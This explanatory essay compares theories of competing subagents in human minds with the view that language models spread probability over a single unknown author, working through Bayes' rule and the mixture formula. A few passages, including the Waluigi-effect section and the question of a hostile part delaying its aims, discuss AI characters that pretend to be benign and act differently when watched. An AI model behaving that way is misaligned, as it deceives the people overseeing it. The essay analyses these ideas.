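# Competing subagents in people and uncertainty about a single author in language models

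## What subagents, personas and a mixture over authors are

Psychologists and AI researchers both sometimes describe a single mind as many agents, but they can mean very different things. One claim is that a person contains several parts with their own aims, all active at once, which compete to control what the person does. The other is that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, spreads its predictions over many characters who might be writing, because the text so far does not determine which one is. The two claims sound alike, and people often confuse them.

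In theories of human subagents, a subagent is a part of a mind that has its own aims and can push behaviour towards them. For example, a dieter looking at a cake wants to eat it and at the same time wants to refuse it. These theories explain her conflict by attributing the two wants to different parts of her mind. The conflict is in the dieter, so an observer who knew everything about her would still find it.

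An anonymous letter begins, "I looked after your mother in her last weeks, and she told me about the money," and breaks off halfway. The writer could be a nurse with a message to pass on or a con man who reads the death notices. A language model predicting the next words should give both some probability. The uncertainty is all in the model's prediction. The writer knows which of the two they are, and an observer who knew where the letter came from would know too.

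### Prediction, authors and personas

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe its job roughly as predicting which tokens are likely to come next in a given sequence, if the sequence comes from the same source as the huge body of public text on the internet. The model outputs a list of probabilities over possible next tokens. A separate step draws one token from that list, adds it to the text and puts the longer text back through the model. The sentence a reader sees is therefore one of many that this process could have produced.

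A base model has had only this training in prediction. Predicting text well requires some knowledge of people, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. In the base model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Producing this continuation requires some representation of what Linda doesn't know, what David wants, and what kind of story the implied author is telling.

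Linda and David are personas, which are characters with traits, beliefs and aims that a language model can write as. An author is the source that a predictor takes to have produced the text, and one author can write several personas. Linda and David have opposed interests, but a single author can write both without being in conflict, so opposed characters in a text are weak evidence that opposed agents produced it.

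Developers turn a base model into a product by post-training it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the network so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. A base model can already play this character to some extent if the prompt looks like a transcript of such a dialogue. Marks and colleagues mention an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Under their persona selection model, post-training refines the character, and the network still works by predicting text. Whether or not this is right, the Assistant is a persona, distinct from the network that generates its text.

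The remaining terms describe how a predictor handles doubt about the author. The prior is what it expects, before reading the letter, about who sends letters of this kind. Suppose the prior is nine nurses to one con man. The letter then asks for the reader's bank details, which a con man is ten times as likely to do as a nurse. The odds are now nine to ten, or about even, and these revised probabilities are called the posterior. The predictor can then predict the next word with a mixture, which averages the prediction for a nurse and the prediction for a con man, weighting each by that author's posterior probability.

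Averaging predictions over possible writers differs from predicting what an average writer would say. Suppose a letter could be from a nurse or a con man. A model that predicts letters well spreads its probability across continuations by either writer, but gives little probability to any continuation that switches between them, because real letters hardly ever do. Making the continuations vaguer than a real writer's would not improve its predictions either. The uncertainty about who is writing is in the model's probabilities, not in the letter or its sender.

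This needs a qualification once the model writes the second half of the letter itself, since then no hidden fact exists about who wrote that half. Shanahan and colleagues bring out the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, puts yes-or-no questions to it, gives up, and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. It had never settled on one. (As they concede, this is easy to get round, for example by having the system record an object in a hidden note.)

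In the same way, a model that continues the same unfinished letter twice might write as a nurse the first time and as a con man the second. The probabilities here reflect who tends to write openings like this one in the texts the model learned from. This is still uncertainty about who the author is, and it involves nobody who wants two things at once.

### How the two pictures ran together

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early and unusually clear statement of the single-author picture. It claims that a model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers a rough and partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes.

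The first illustration is an imaginary encyclopedia written by a committee whose members disagree. A third of them believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the last third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single contributor, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

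The network's own articles resembled those of individual contributors. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first camp, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the contributors who believe everything. After the fifth token of an article, a simple statistical readout from the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state for articles from the first camp, the network produced that camp's propositions 89% of the time.

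The encyclopedia as a whole was full of disagreement, but each article had a single author. Even an article that contradicted itself was written by one confused author, a believer in everything, rather than by several who disagreed.

Andreas also concludes that the network is not an agent with something to communicate, because it does not keep a consistent view of its toy world from one sample to the next. In his account, only the individual authors that the network models have beliefs.

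This network was small and trained on artificial sentences, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors less cleanly. Given a text whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before his mother died, one real model generated a continuation in which she always made it for him when he was a child. Andreas counts this as a failure to model any coherent author.

A model does not start committed to any set of beliefs, and each word it samples adds information about the speaker. If it happens to sample "sentient" after "The best evidence that rutabagas are", it must then predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say.

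In the same year the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of language models as simulators, and Shanahan and colleagues adopted the vocabulary. They use "simulator" for the base model together with the sampling step and a user interface, and "simulacra" for the characters that appear when it runs. The distinction is useful because it stops people from crediting the simulator with a character's beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues are firm that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own.

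They also argue that a chatbot built on a base model is more like an improviser than an actor who studies one part in advance, because it starts with a range of characters and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They call this range a "superposition of simulacra" and define a superposition as a distribution over all possible simulacra. By that definition, it is close to the posterior in the letter example, with characters in place of authors.

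But the word "superposition" comes from quantum physics, where popular accounts describe a thing as being in several states at once, so a reader who misses the definition can easily conclude that several beings are present at once. Shanahan and colleagues add that they do not mean to imply that simulacra are explicitly represented inside the system, and they take no stance on whether this is the case.

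Other writers were less careful. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, describes a prior over the processes that might have generated a text, and a roughly Bayesian update on the prompt. This fits the single-author picture, but Nardo then writes that the model "is simulating every process consistent with the prompt", which sounds like many processes running at once. Nardo explicitly leaves open whether simulacra literally exist or are only a loose way of talking.

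The Waluigi effect is that training a model towards some trait is supposed to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo's example is Bob, a character who says he hates croissants. Bob may mean it, or he may secretly love them and be pretending. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretender a waluigi. Nardo argues that a chatbot playing Bob will tend to end up as the pretender, because the pretender can say anything the sincere Bob would say, while a single kind remark about croissants rules out the sincere Bob.

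All of this can be restated as evidence for one of two guesses about a single character, Bob, who is either sincere or pretending. Restating it this way also makes the argument look less secure, because every hostile remark that a pretender would be slightly less likely to make counts in favour of the sincere Bob. Nardo, though, describes the waluigis as working diligently because they know that someone is watching, which makes a guess with a low probability sound like a subagent waiting to act.

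*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a composition of agents and formalises the Waluigi effect in those terms. One of its theorems suggests that a mixture over authors can't simply be reinterpreted as a composition of agents. It shows that a condition called strict unanimity among the component agents is impossible under linear pooling, which averages the components' predictions, as a mixture does. With at least three possible outcomes, the condition can hold under logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the components' weighted probabilities so that every component affects every word.

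### How many, in which sense

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "many" without saying whether it means how many agents exist, how many are being computed, or how many are acting. For the dieter, if the theory of subagents is right, all three numbers are two, because two parts of her exist, her brain is running both, and both are acting. In the example of the letter, the three numbers are not all the same.

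One person wrote the letter. If the predictor considers a third candidate, such as a cousin playing a prank, there is one more hypothesis about who that person is. Similarly, a model can assign some probability to thousands of possible authors without any additional agents existing.

The list of probabilities doesn't show how many agents the model computes internally. The network might work out the nurse's next words and the con man's next words separately and then combine them. Or it might keep a single estimate of how honest the writer sounds and use it to adjust one shared prediction. Both methods could produce exactly the same list. Even the 98% readout in the encyclopedia experiment shows only that the network's state carried information about the type of author. It doesn't show that the network was simulating several authors at once.

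A system can compute an agent's plans without acting on that agent's wishes. A chess player may work out her opponent's plan in great detail, but she doesn't choose her moves to help it succeed. A language model could likewise compute a con man in detail purely to estimate what he would write. In a mixture over authors, his weight rises when the text looks more like a con man's work, regardless of what he would want to happen. A subagent, by contrast, pushes towards an outcome because it serves the subagent's aims.

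Shanahan and colleagues deny that any agent with its own agenda stands behind the characters of a base model. Marks and colleagues, writing about post-trained assistants, are less sure. They contrast two images. In one, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They leave open how far either image holds. Even the alien creature would be a single agent playing a character, which is a different worry from several subagents competing over the next word.

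The question is which of the two pictures fits what language models do, and whether the answer differs between base and post-trained models. The answer affects whether changing the text can correct a model's behavior. Suppose a polite chatbot turns hostile halfway through a conversation. If the conversation had made a hostile character more probable, different evidence in the text should bring the polite one back. If a hostile part had been pursuing its own goals all along, the same change might only teach that part to delay acting on them.

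## The view that a person contains agents competing at the same moment

In *Republic*, Plato argued that every person contains parts with goals of their own. He started from the ordinary fact that people are sometimes thirsty and still refuse to drink.

### Plato's argument from thirst

Socrates, the main speaker in the dialogue, begins with the rule that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same part of itself, towards the same object, at the same time. If a mind seems to do this, he says, more than one thing is at work in it.

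He then deals with some apparent exceptions, in which one thing seems to do opposite things at once but different parts of it do each. When a man stands still and waves his hands, part of him is at rest and another part moves. When a top spins in place, its axis stands still while its rim goes round. People say that an archer's hands push the bow away and pull it towards him, but one hand pushes and the other pulls.

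Socrates then treats wanting something and rejecting it as opposites, like pulling and pushing. He also insists that thirst is a desire for drink in general, not for cold drink or good drink. The argument depends on this, because if thirst were a desire for good drink, thirst alone might turn a person away from bad water, and Socrates could not infer that anything else in the person was resisting.

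Finally, Socrates observes that thirsty people often refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink, and something else forbids it and wins. By the rule about opposites, a single part cannot do both. He calls the part that calculates "reason" and the part that hungers, thirsts and lusts "appetite".

Socrates adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger, and supports it with a story about a man called Leontius. On his way up to Athens from its port, Leontius saw corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also repelled, so he covered his head. Eventually the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies, opened his eyes wide and told them to take their fill of the fine sight. Socrates concludes that anger can fight against appetite. He also separates anger from reason, because children are full of rage from birth but start to reason much later, if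 at all.

Socrates treats the rule about opposites as a hypothesis and says that if it turns out to be false, all the conclusions he has drawn from it no longer hold.

### Whether conflicting desires need more than one agent

The argument works only if no simpler explanation fits the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* lists the ways one soul could hold opposed attitudes without breaking the rule. The attitudes might occur at different times, even in rapid alternation, which is how Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict. They might concern different things, as when someone wants champagne and also wants a martini. Or they might belong to different parts of the soul, which is Plato's answer.

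Someone choosing between champagne and a martini does not need a separate part for each drink, because the two desires have different objects. This limits the number of parts, but some scholars worry that Plato's appetite contains so many attitudes that it would have to split again.

A more serious difficulty is that a single agent can see reasons on both sides of a question. A woman who wants a coat but also wants to keep the £300 it costs may hesitate while she weighs the coat against the money. Nobody would explain her hesitation by saying that she contains two agents. A thirsty patient whose doctor has told her not to drink before an operation could be doing the same thing, weighing the pleasure of drinking against the danger.

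Leontius is a better case for Plato than the thirsty man, because his desire still moves him after he has decided against it. Once the shopper concludes that the coat costs too much, her wish for it no longer moves her to buy it. Leontius concludes that he shouldn't look at the bodies, and even covers his head, but he ends up standing over them anyway. He curses his eyes while he is looking, so he still condemns the act as he performs it. A defender of the single agent therefore can't easily say that he simply changed his mind as he got closer. A desire that keeps pushing after the person has decided looks much more like a separate agent than an outweighed consideration does.

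Scholars disagree about how literally to take Plato's parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some treat them as merely conceptual, like subsets of a set. The entry favors a literal reading of Socrates, in which each part resembles an independent agent with its own beliefs, emotions and desires. It also notes that the argument from conflict can show that a division exists somewhere, but not what lies on either side of it.

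Plato looks at whole lives to show that the parts of the soul have lasting aims, which a single refusal to drink when thirsty could not show. Some people organise their lives around wisdom, others around honour and others around money, and he traces these ways of living to the rule of reason, spirit and appetite respectively. He still holds that each person has one soul, and we blame Leontius himself, not only his appetite, for staring at corpses.

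### Minds without a central ruler

Plato thought that reason should rule in a well-ordered soul. Most modern accounts of subagents don't assume a natural ruler, so they have to explain how a collection of parts gets anything done.

Minsky (1986), in the section "Conflict" of *The Society of Mind*, imagines a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder stacks the blocks, and an agent called Wrecker knocks them down. Wrecker depends on Builder for something to smash, but the two conflict when the tower is tall enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Both work under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

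Minsky suggests that conflicts tend to move up this hierarchy. A long dispute between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks, so the child may turn to the dolls. If the dispute continues, it weakens Play as a whole, and Eat or Sleep may take over. The *Glossary of Terms* taken from Minsky's book lists this as the Principle of Non-Compromise. As a rough prediction, a child who can't settle whether the tower is finished will go and get a snack rather than build a tower of intermediate height.

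Minsky's agents can be much simpler than Plato's parts. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares the simplest ones to a subroutine in a computer program. A common type, the K-line, only switches on a particular set of other agents. Singh traces the theory to the late 1960s, when Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot that copied structures made of children's blocks. They found that no method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out a shape by vision without also using knowledge of what shapes to expect.

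In an unpublished 1976 draft, Minsky and Papert proposed that people's conversations with themselves really happen and that the participants really exist, but denied that any of the agents had significant intelligence by itself. Singh warns against picturing the agents as a human community, because people are versatile and these agents are narrow specialists. Most of them fall short of being subagents because, like K-lines, they have no aim they could pursue against the rest of the mind, though Builder and Wrecker come much closer.

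*A cognitive theory of consciousness* (Baars, 1988) describes how specialists like these could communicate. Baars imagines an auditorium of experts, each with a private jargon, and a single large blackboard at the front. Everyone can read whatever is written on it, but it has no room for contradictory messages, so the experts compete to write on it, sometimes by forming coalitions. The blackboard is the "global workspace". Baars proposes that its messages are the contents of consciousness and that the experts are unconscious processes in the brain.

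Each expert decides what to take on, without a chairman to assign the work, and different experts can act as the executive for different jobs. The arrangement is slow, so Baars expects the brain to use it mainly for problems that no single expert can solve. With practice, one expert learns to do the whole job, and the skill becomes automatic.

He shows the experts interpreting a children's rhyme, "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". Spoken aloud, the line has almost no gaps between the words, so "I scream" and "ice cream" sound alike. One expert proposes words that fit the sounds, another checks the grammar, and another predicts what the speaker is likely to mean. At first they conclude that a frightened person is screaming, but they revise this when ice cream is mentioned at the end.

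These specialists compete over what a sentence means. The grammar specialist isn't trying to affect whether the children get ice cream. Competition for a workspace is therefore weak evidence of subagents until we know what the competitors are trying to bring about. Baars also extends the model to goals. He proposes that a conscious image of a goal tends to trigger the matching action unless another goal competes with it. On this account, indecision is a competition between goals, and the goal that wins controls the action.

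Some writers on AI and rationality took up this picture and combined it with psychotherapy. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence introduction*, summarises a series of essays that starts from the global workspace and arrives at something close to Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats a person as interacting parts, some of which act as "protectors". In Sotala's model, subagents vote on what enters consciousness, and akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) happens when they disagree about what to do.

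Sotala also describes when a person will manage to change a habit. The mind as a whole must assign a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better, no heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, can be blocking it, and the person's life must have enough slack to try something new. For example, someone might fully agree that she should speak up in meetings but still stay silent because one protector thinks it will probably go badly.

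That protector could have an aim of its own, such as avoiding humiliation, or it could share all her aims but expect the meeting to go worse than the rest of her does. The remedies would differ, since one good meeting might correct a forecast without making a part stop caring about humiliation. In summaries of the account, Sotala describes both subagents with "differing ideas" about the best course of action and subagents that suppress others, so the account seems to allow for both possibilities.

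Sotala says the therapeutic theory put him off for a long time because it sounded fake and his own mind didn't feel split. Introspection is also a doubtful way to check the theory. One reader of the series reported that when they looked inward for agents, some promptly appeared and began arguing about whether they represented anything real in the brain.

### Bidding for control

The accounts so far leave open what determines which agent wins. Whether agents vote or compete for the blackboard, there must be some measure of their strength, and calling the winner "stronger" after the fact doesn't explain why it won. *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, a chapter of Humphrys's doctoral thesis, gives a measure precise enough to program.

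Humphrys's artificial creature contains several agents, each of which could run the body alone. In every situation, each agent suggests an action and gives it a number called a W-value. A simple gate picks the action with the highest W-value, and the creature performs it. Each agent has no information about the others or the creature's overall purpose, and in his phrase more or less "believes itself to be the entire nervous system".

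His main illustration has two agents, Food and Hide. Hide always suggests going into hiding, with a constant W-value. Food suggests looking for food, and its W-value falls once the creature is carrying some. For example, with made-up numbers, Hide's W-value might always be 3, while Food's is 5 when the creature is empty-handed and 1 when it has food. The creature goes out to look for food when it has none, because 5 is higher than 3. Once it picks some up, Hide's 3 is higher than Food's 1, so it carries the food home to hide.

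Neither agent has a plan to fetch food and then take it somewhere safe, though an observer would see a sensible forager following one. Hide always tries to hide and has no information about why it sometimes succeeds. Humphrys compares this with a conventional program that produces the same behaviour from a single set of instructions, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour alone which design produced it.

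Humphrys wants the agents to learn their bids rather than have a designer set them by hand. Each agent has its own rewards and uses reinforcement learning to estimate Q(x, a), the future reward it can expect if the creature takes action a in situation x. Rewards further in the future count for less. The agent's best action is the one with the highest estimate, and the estimates also show how much expected reward the agent would lose if the creature did something else.

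His preferred bid is the expected loss from not getting its way. If agent i favours action a_i, and the current winner k favours a_k, then the bid of agent i in situation x is

W_i(x) = Q_i(x, a_i) − Q_i(x, a_k).

Suppose Food expects a reward of 10 if the creature walks to some berries and 4 if it goes to its nest. While Hide is in control and heading for the nest, Food loses 6, so it learns to bid 6. If the berries were next to the nest, going to the nest would bring Food 9, so it would lose only 1 and learn to bid 1. Food would want the berries just as much as before, but it would have little reason to bid against Hide when Hide is going almost the same way.

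An agent can therefore bid low because nothing that happens in the situation matters to it. For example, an agent for avoiding predators may keep suggesting random movements when no predator is near, but it loses nothing when the creature ignores them. An agent can also bid low when the situation matters a great deal to it, if another agent is already doing something suitable. The learned loss is low in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish between them.

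Humphrys finds problems with simpler bidding rules. If every losing agent raised its bid, all the bids would climb without limit. If winners also lowered theirs, control would pass back and forth forever. He also tries setting an agent's bid to the number of standard deviations by which its favourite action exceeds the average of the available actions. With two unequal actions, the better one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average, so an agent that would lose a great deal by not getting its favourite action would bid the same as one that would lose very little.

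The loss-based rule does settle on a winner. An agent outbids the leader and takes over whenever it would lose more under that leader than the leader has bid. The winning bid rises at each change, and Humphrys shows that with n agents the process must stop within n steps. With several agents, though, the final winner can depend on which one happened to lead at the start, because the rule never compares all the possible losses at once. Two identical creatures could therefore behave differently in the same situation because of a chance difference early in their histories.

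### A committee whose members can veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses history in a different way, as an argument for describing a person as several agents. The usual argument for describing someone as a single agent is that a person with circular preferences will waste money. If she pays to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, she ends up with what she started with and has less money. Theorists conclude that anyone who avoids such waste behaves as if she were maximising one quantity, her utility.

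Wentworth objects that some preferences avoid the waste and still don't fit a single utility function. For example, someone might refuse to trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom when she has pepperoni, and refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni when she has mushroom. She isn't indifferent, since an indifferent person would swap either way for free. She will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. No sequence of trades can exploit her, because she never trades her way back to a pizza she gave up.

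A committee of two reproduces her choices exactly. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushroom, and each can veto any change. If we write their utilities as a pair, with the pepperoni member's first, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both toppings together are (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade only if neither number falls. It accepts a trade from plain cheese to pepperoni, or from pepperoni to both toppings. The pepperoni member blocks a trade from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse.

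Wentworth argues that this works for any preferences that never form a circle, as long as there are finitely many options, though more complicated preferences may need more members. The approach also covers preferences that depend on how someone reached their present situation. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He treats "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as two different situations, then finds a committee for the enlarged set.

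He offers this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain negotiating subagents, since human behaviour seems to depend heavily on its history. He hypothesises that in most situations people choose approximately as a committee would. He would bet that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several separate optimisers negotiating than like one, though he expects neither picture to be complete.

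The mathematics shows only that a committee could have made these choices. A single person could also have made them by keeping what she has unless the alternative is at least as good in both toppings. The committee's two members might be real processes in her head or just a way of describing her behaviour. Finding out which would require evidence beyond the choices, such as evidence of a process that represents pepperoni as a goal and acts to get it.

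The veto also fits badly with people who act against their own judgement. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that this akrasia looks more like a tug-of-war than a vote that must be unanimous. Another reader replied that unanimity might be needed only among the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision. This fix seems reasonable, but it brings back the question of what makes a subagent strong. In the committee, a member who would lose a little has the same veto as one who would lose everything, whereas Humphrys's agents make small bids when they would lose only a little.

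### Whether the parts act at once

Some conflicts within a person can be explained without competing parts. Someone sets her alarm for six, fully intending to run before work, but when it rings she switches it off and goes back to sleep. One could describe an evening self and a morning self with different preferences, but each is in charge at a different time, and the evening self can influence the morning only by preparing for it, for example by putting the alarm on the other side of the room. Plato's rule about opposites allows this, because the opposed attitudes occur at different times.

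The view that parts compete simultaneously is stronger. It requires the wish to run to be active at six o'clock, opposing the urge to reach for the alarm. Hobbes's rapid alternation is the obvious challenge. Some ancient Stoics held a similar view, that reason and passion were a single faculty turning one way and then the other too quickly for anyone to notice. Introspection can't decide the matter. Most people would say that they go on wanting the cake while they tell themselves not to eat it, but alternation too quick to notice would feel the same.

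Some of the laboratory findings Baars draws on show the mind doing several things at once. A person listening to one stream of speech may suddenly hear her own name in another stream that she was ignoring, so something must have been analysing the ignored speech. But conscious contents seem to come one at a time. A drawing of a wire cube can seem to point up or down, but nobody sees it both ways at once. Baars explains both observations by proposing that many unconscious processes run in parallel and compete for one workspace.

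Hearing one's own name is evidence of parallel processing, but it doesn't involve opposed aims. Baars illustrates those with slips of the tongue. He imagines a man who is furious with a friend and can't admit it. When the friend suggests lunch, the man means to say "I'd like to meet you very badly" but says "I'd like to beat you very madly". If asked, he would sincerely deny being angry.

Baars and his colleagues tried to produce such slips experimentally. In a 1979 study, men who scored high on a measure of sexual guilt made sexual slips of the tongue. In a 1986 study, people given a hypnotic suggestion of anger produced angry double meanings. Baars interprets the results as signs of a goal that the speaker disavows. In his view, one goal controls what the person deliberately says, while the disavowed goal enters consciousness just long enough to trigger a few words that were already prepared.

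Even on this reading, the rival goals take turns on the blackboard, and the excluded one gets a very short turn. The simultaneous activity happens behind the blackboard, and the slip reveals it only indirectly. Baars adds that the slips may come from the normal working of voluntary control and need not express a deep, lasting conflict. He also says that the part of his theory linking goal-images to action needs much more testing.

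A 1987 study that Baars cites comes closer to showing opposed responses at the same time. Women with high scores for sexual guilt showed more physical arousal to an erotic recording than women with low scores, but reported less. Still, a single embarrassed agent could feel aroused and choose not to say so, so the result doesn't require a second agent with its own aims.

These findings support simultaneous activity more strongly than they support simultaneous agents. They also suggest considering simultaneity separately for unconscious processing, conscious thought and action. Many unconscious processes can run in parallel while consciousness holds only one coherent message. Action can be even more limited. In Humphrys's creature, every agent suggests an action at every step, and the body carries out one of them.

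### Marks of a competing subagent

It makes sense to call a process a competing subagent only if it is active at the same time as its rivals, has aims of its own, and has influence that depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

The evening and morning selves lack the first property if each is inactive while the other is in control. This property is the hardest to establish from outside, since a fast enough alternation produces the same behaviour. It requires evidence that the losing side was still active while the winning side acted, and wavering between two options is not enough. Leontius cursing his own eyes is therefore more persuasive than a shopper hesitating over a coat.

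Baars's language specialists are active together and disagree, but they lack aims, since none of them gains anything from the sentence coming out as "ice cream". Hide is far simpler than any of those specialists, but it does have an aim. It favours one outcome in every situation, whatever the other agents are doing, and would drive the creature there if the others disappeared.

Stakes are what most clearly separate a subagent from a guess about who is writing, whose weight follows evidence. Suppose we double every reward that Food gets from eating and leave the rest of the creature's world alone. Once it has relearned its estimates, Food bids twice as much as before against the same rival action, and it may win situations that it used to lose. Nothing about the berries has become more likely. Compare the unfinished letter that might come from a nurse or from a con man. Doubling the money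 that the con man hopes to steal does not by itself make it any likelier that he wrote the letter. (It would if larger sums attracted more con men, but then the sum of money is evidence about the writer.)

In people, evidence about the world and changes in what a part stands to lose are often mixed. If a doctor tells a thirsty patient that the water is contaminated, she learns something about the water, and the part of her that wants to stay healthy now has much more to lose. A fair test would have to change what a part stands to lose without changing the evidence about the world. The berry example allows this because Humphrys can set each agent's rewards directly, which nobody can do with the parts of a person.

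## The view that a language model is unsure which single author is writing

If a language model is merely unsure who is writing, the weight it gives each possible author should depend only on the evidence. Probability theory gives an exact rule for this, so the view is easier to state precisely than most theories of subagents.

### The mixture formula

Written as a formula, the mixture for the unfinished letter multiplies each author's weight by the probability that this author would write a given next word, and adds up the results:

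P(next word | text) = sum over authors of P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule supplies the weights, P(author | text):

P(author | text) = P(author) × P(text | author) ÷ P(text)

Here P(author) is the prior, and P(text | author) is the probability that this author would write exactly this text. P(text) is the same for every author, so it only scales the weights to add up to one. A predictor can also update after each word, by multiplying each author's weight by the probability that author gave to that word and then rescaling.

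If each text in a collection comes from one source that the predictor cannot see, a perfect predictor has to use this formula or an equivalent, because the formula gives the true frequency with which each word follows a given opening. Training pushes a model towards these frequencies by giving it a penalty after each word, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Suppose the next word is kind 55% of the time. A model that gives kind words a probability of 0.55 has an average penalty of 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the model instead assumes a kindly author and gives kind words a probability of 0.9, its average penalty rises to 1.09, because the increase in penalty on unkind words outweighs the reduction on kind ones.

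In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call this account of language models the "latent posterior model". For it to hold exactly, they say, the training data must come from a process that draws a hidden source from a prior and then lets that source generate the whole sequence. The network must also have unlimited data and capacity and be trained perfectly. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the formula can only approximate what they do.

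Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the formula to explain why GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt even though it had not been trained specifically to do so. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proposed that one hidden "concept" shapes each training document. In short online biographies, for instance, a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the early sentences, and it can do the same with a list of examples. A later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with being the first to explain the ability this way.

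Such a list makes an odd document, since real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal model still settles on the right concept if each example carries enough information to outweigh these unnatural jumps. The weight of every wrong concept, relative to the right one, then shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks did learn from examples, and the ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training data no better than smaller ones. The theory can't explain this difference because it assumes a model that matches its training data exactly.

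A concept can be an author, but it can also be a topic or a format. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) uses the same formula, with personas in place of concepts, to choose examples for a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a good example is one that the target persona is much more likely to write than the model is in general. With three such examples, a chat version of Llama 2 gave yes-or-no answers that fitted the target persona 88.1% of the time, compared with 71.8% when examples were chosen only for being likely under the persona and 65.5% when there were no examples. Bayes' rule predicts this order, although the method could work well for some other reason.

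In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) applies the formula to base models and calls what they learn from hundreds of millions of writers a "mixture of voices". Kang argues that post-training suppresses much of this variety, so the formula may describe base models better than it describes assistants.

### Choosing an author once or word by word

The formula gives the same distribution of finished texts as a much simpler procedure, in which one author is drawn from the prior at the start and writes everything. This holds even though the formula seems to imply that the model blends its authors again at every word.

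Sampling word by word gives each text the same probability as drawing an author first, because the updates cancel out. When the model samples word by word, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of its second word given the first, and so on to the end. Each of these factors equals P(text including this word) ÷ P(text before this word). When we multiply the factors, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only P(whole text). This equals the sum over authors of P(author) × P(whole text | author), which is the probability of getting the text by drawing an author first.

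*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) covers the case of a single step, where drawing a hidden cause and then an action from it is equivalent to drawing the action from the mixture. Baker and colleagues extend this to whole continuations. If the posterior probability that a con man is writing is 0.5 halfway through the letter, half of the completed letters will be a con man's.

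This equivalence applies only to finished texts. A model that picks an author before writing and a model that never settles on one could produce the same collection of letters. To tell them apart, someone has to generate the ending of a half-written letter several times and see whether the author changes, as in the game of twenty questions.

Each author's weight also stays the same on average when the model samples the next word itself. For example, the character Bob says he hates croissants but might be pretending. If the pretender has a weight of 0.1, he might have a 0.2 probability of giving himself away in his next remark, which the sincere Bob would never do. The pretender's weight then jumps to 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and otherwise falls to about 0.082. His expected weight is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.082, which is still 0.1.

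An ideal mixture that starts with 10% on the pretender therefore ends up as the pretender in no more than 10% of its texts, however long they are. This contradicts Nardo's expectation that a chatbot playing Bob will tend to end up as the pretender, at least for text the model samples by itself. The limit doesn't apply when a user types half of the conversation, because the user can push the weights anywhere. Real models may also break the rule behind this limit, which statisticians call the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it on data whose order carries no information.

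### Two authors and ten words

Suppose there are two possible authors, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5, and every word is either kind or unkind. A writes a kind word with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, regardless of the earlier words.

The mixture gives a kind first word a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the word is kind, A's weight rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.818, and the chance that the second word is kind becomes 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.773. If the first word is unkind, A's weight falls to 0.111, and the chance of a kind second word is 0.278. A's expected weight after one word is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 0.111, which equals its starting weight of 0.5.

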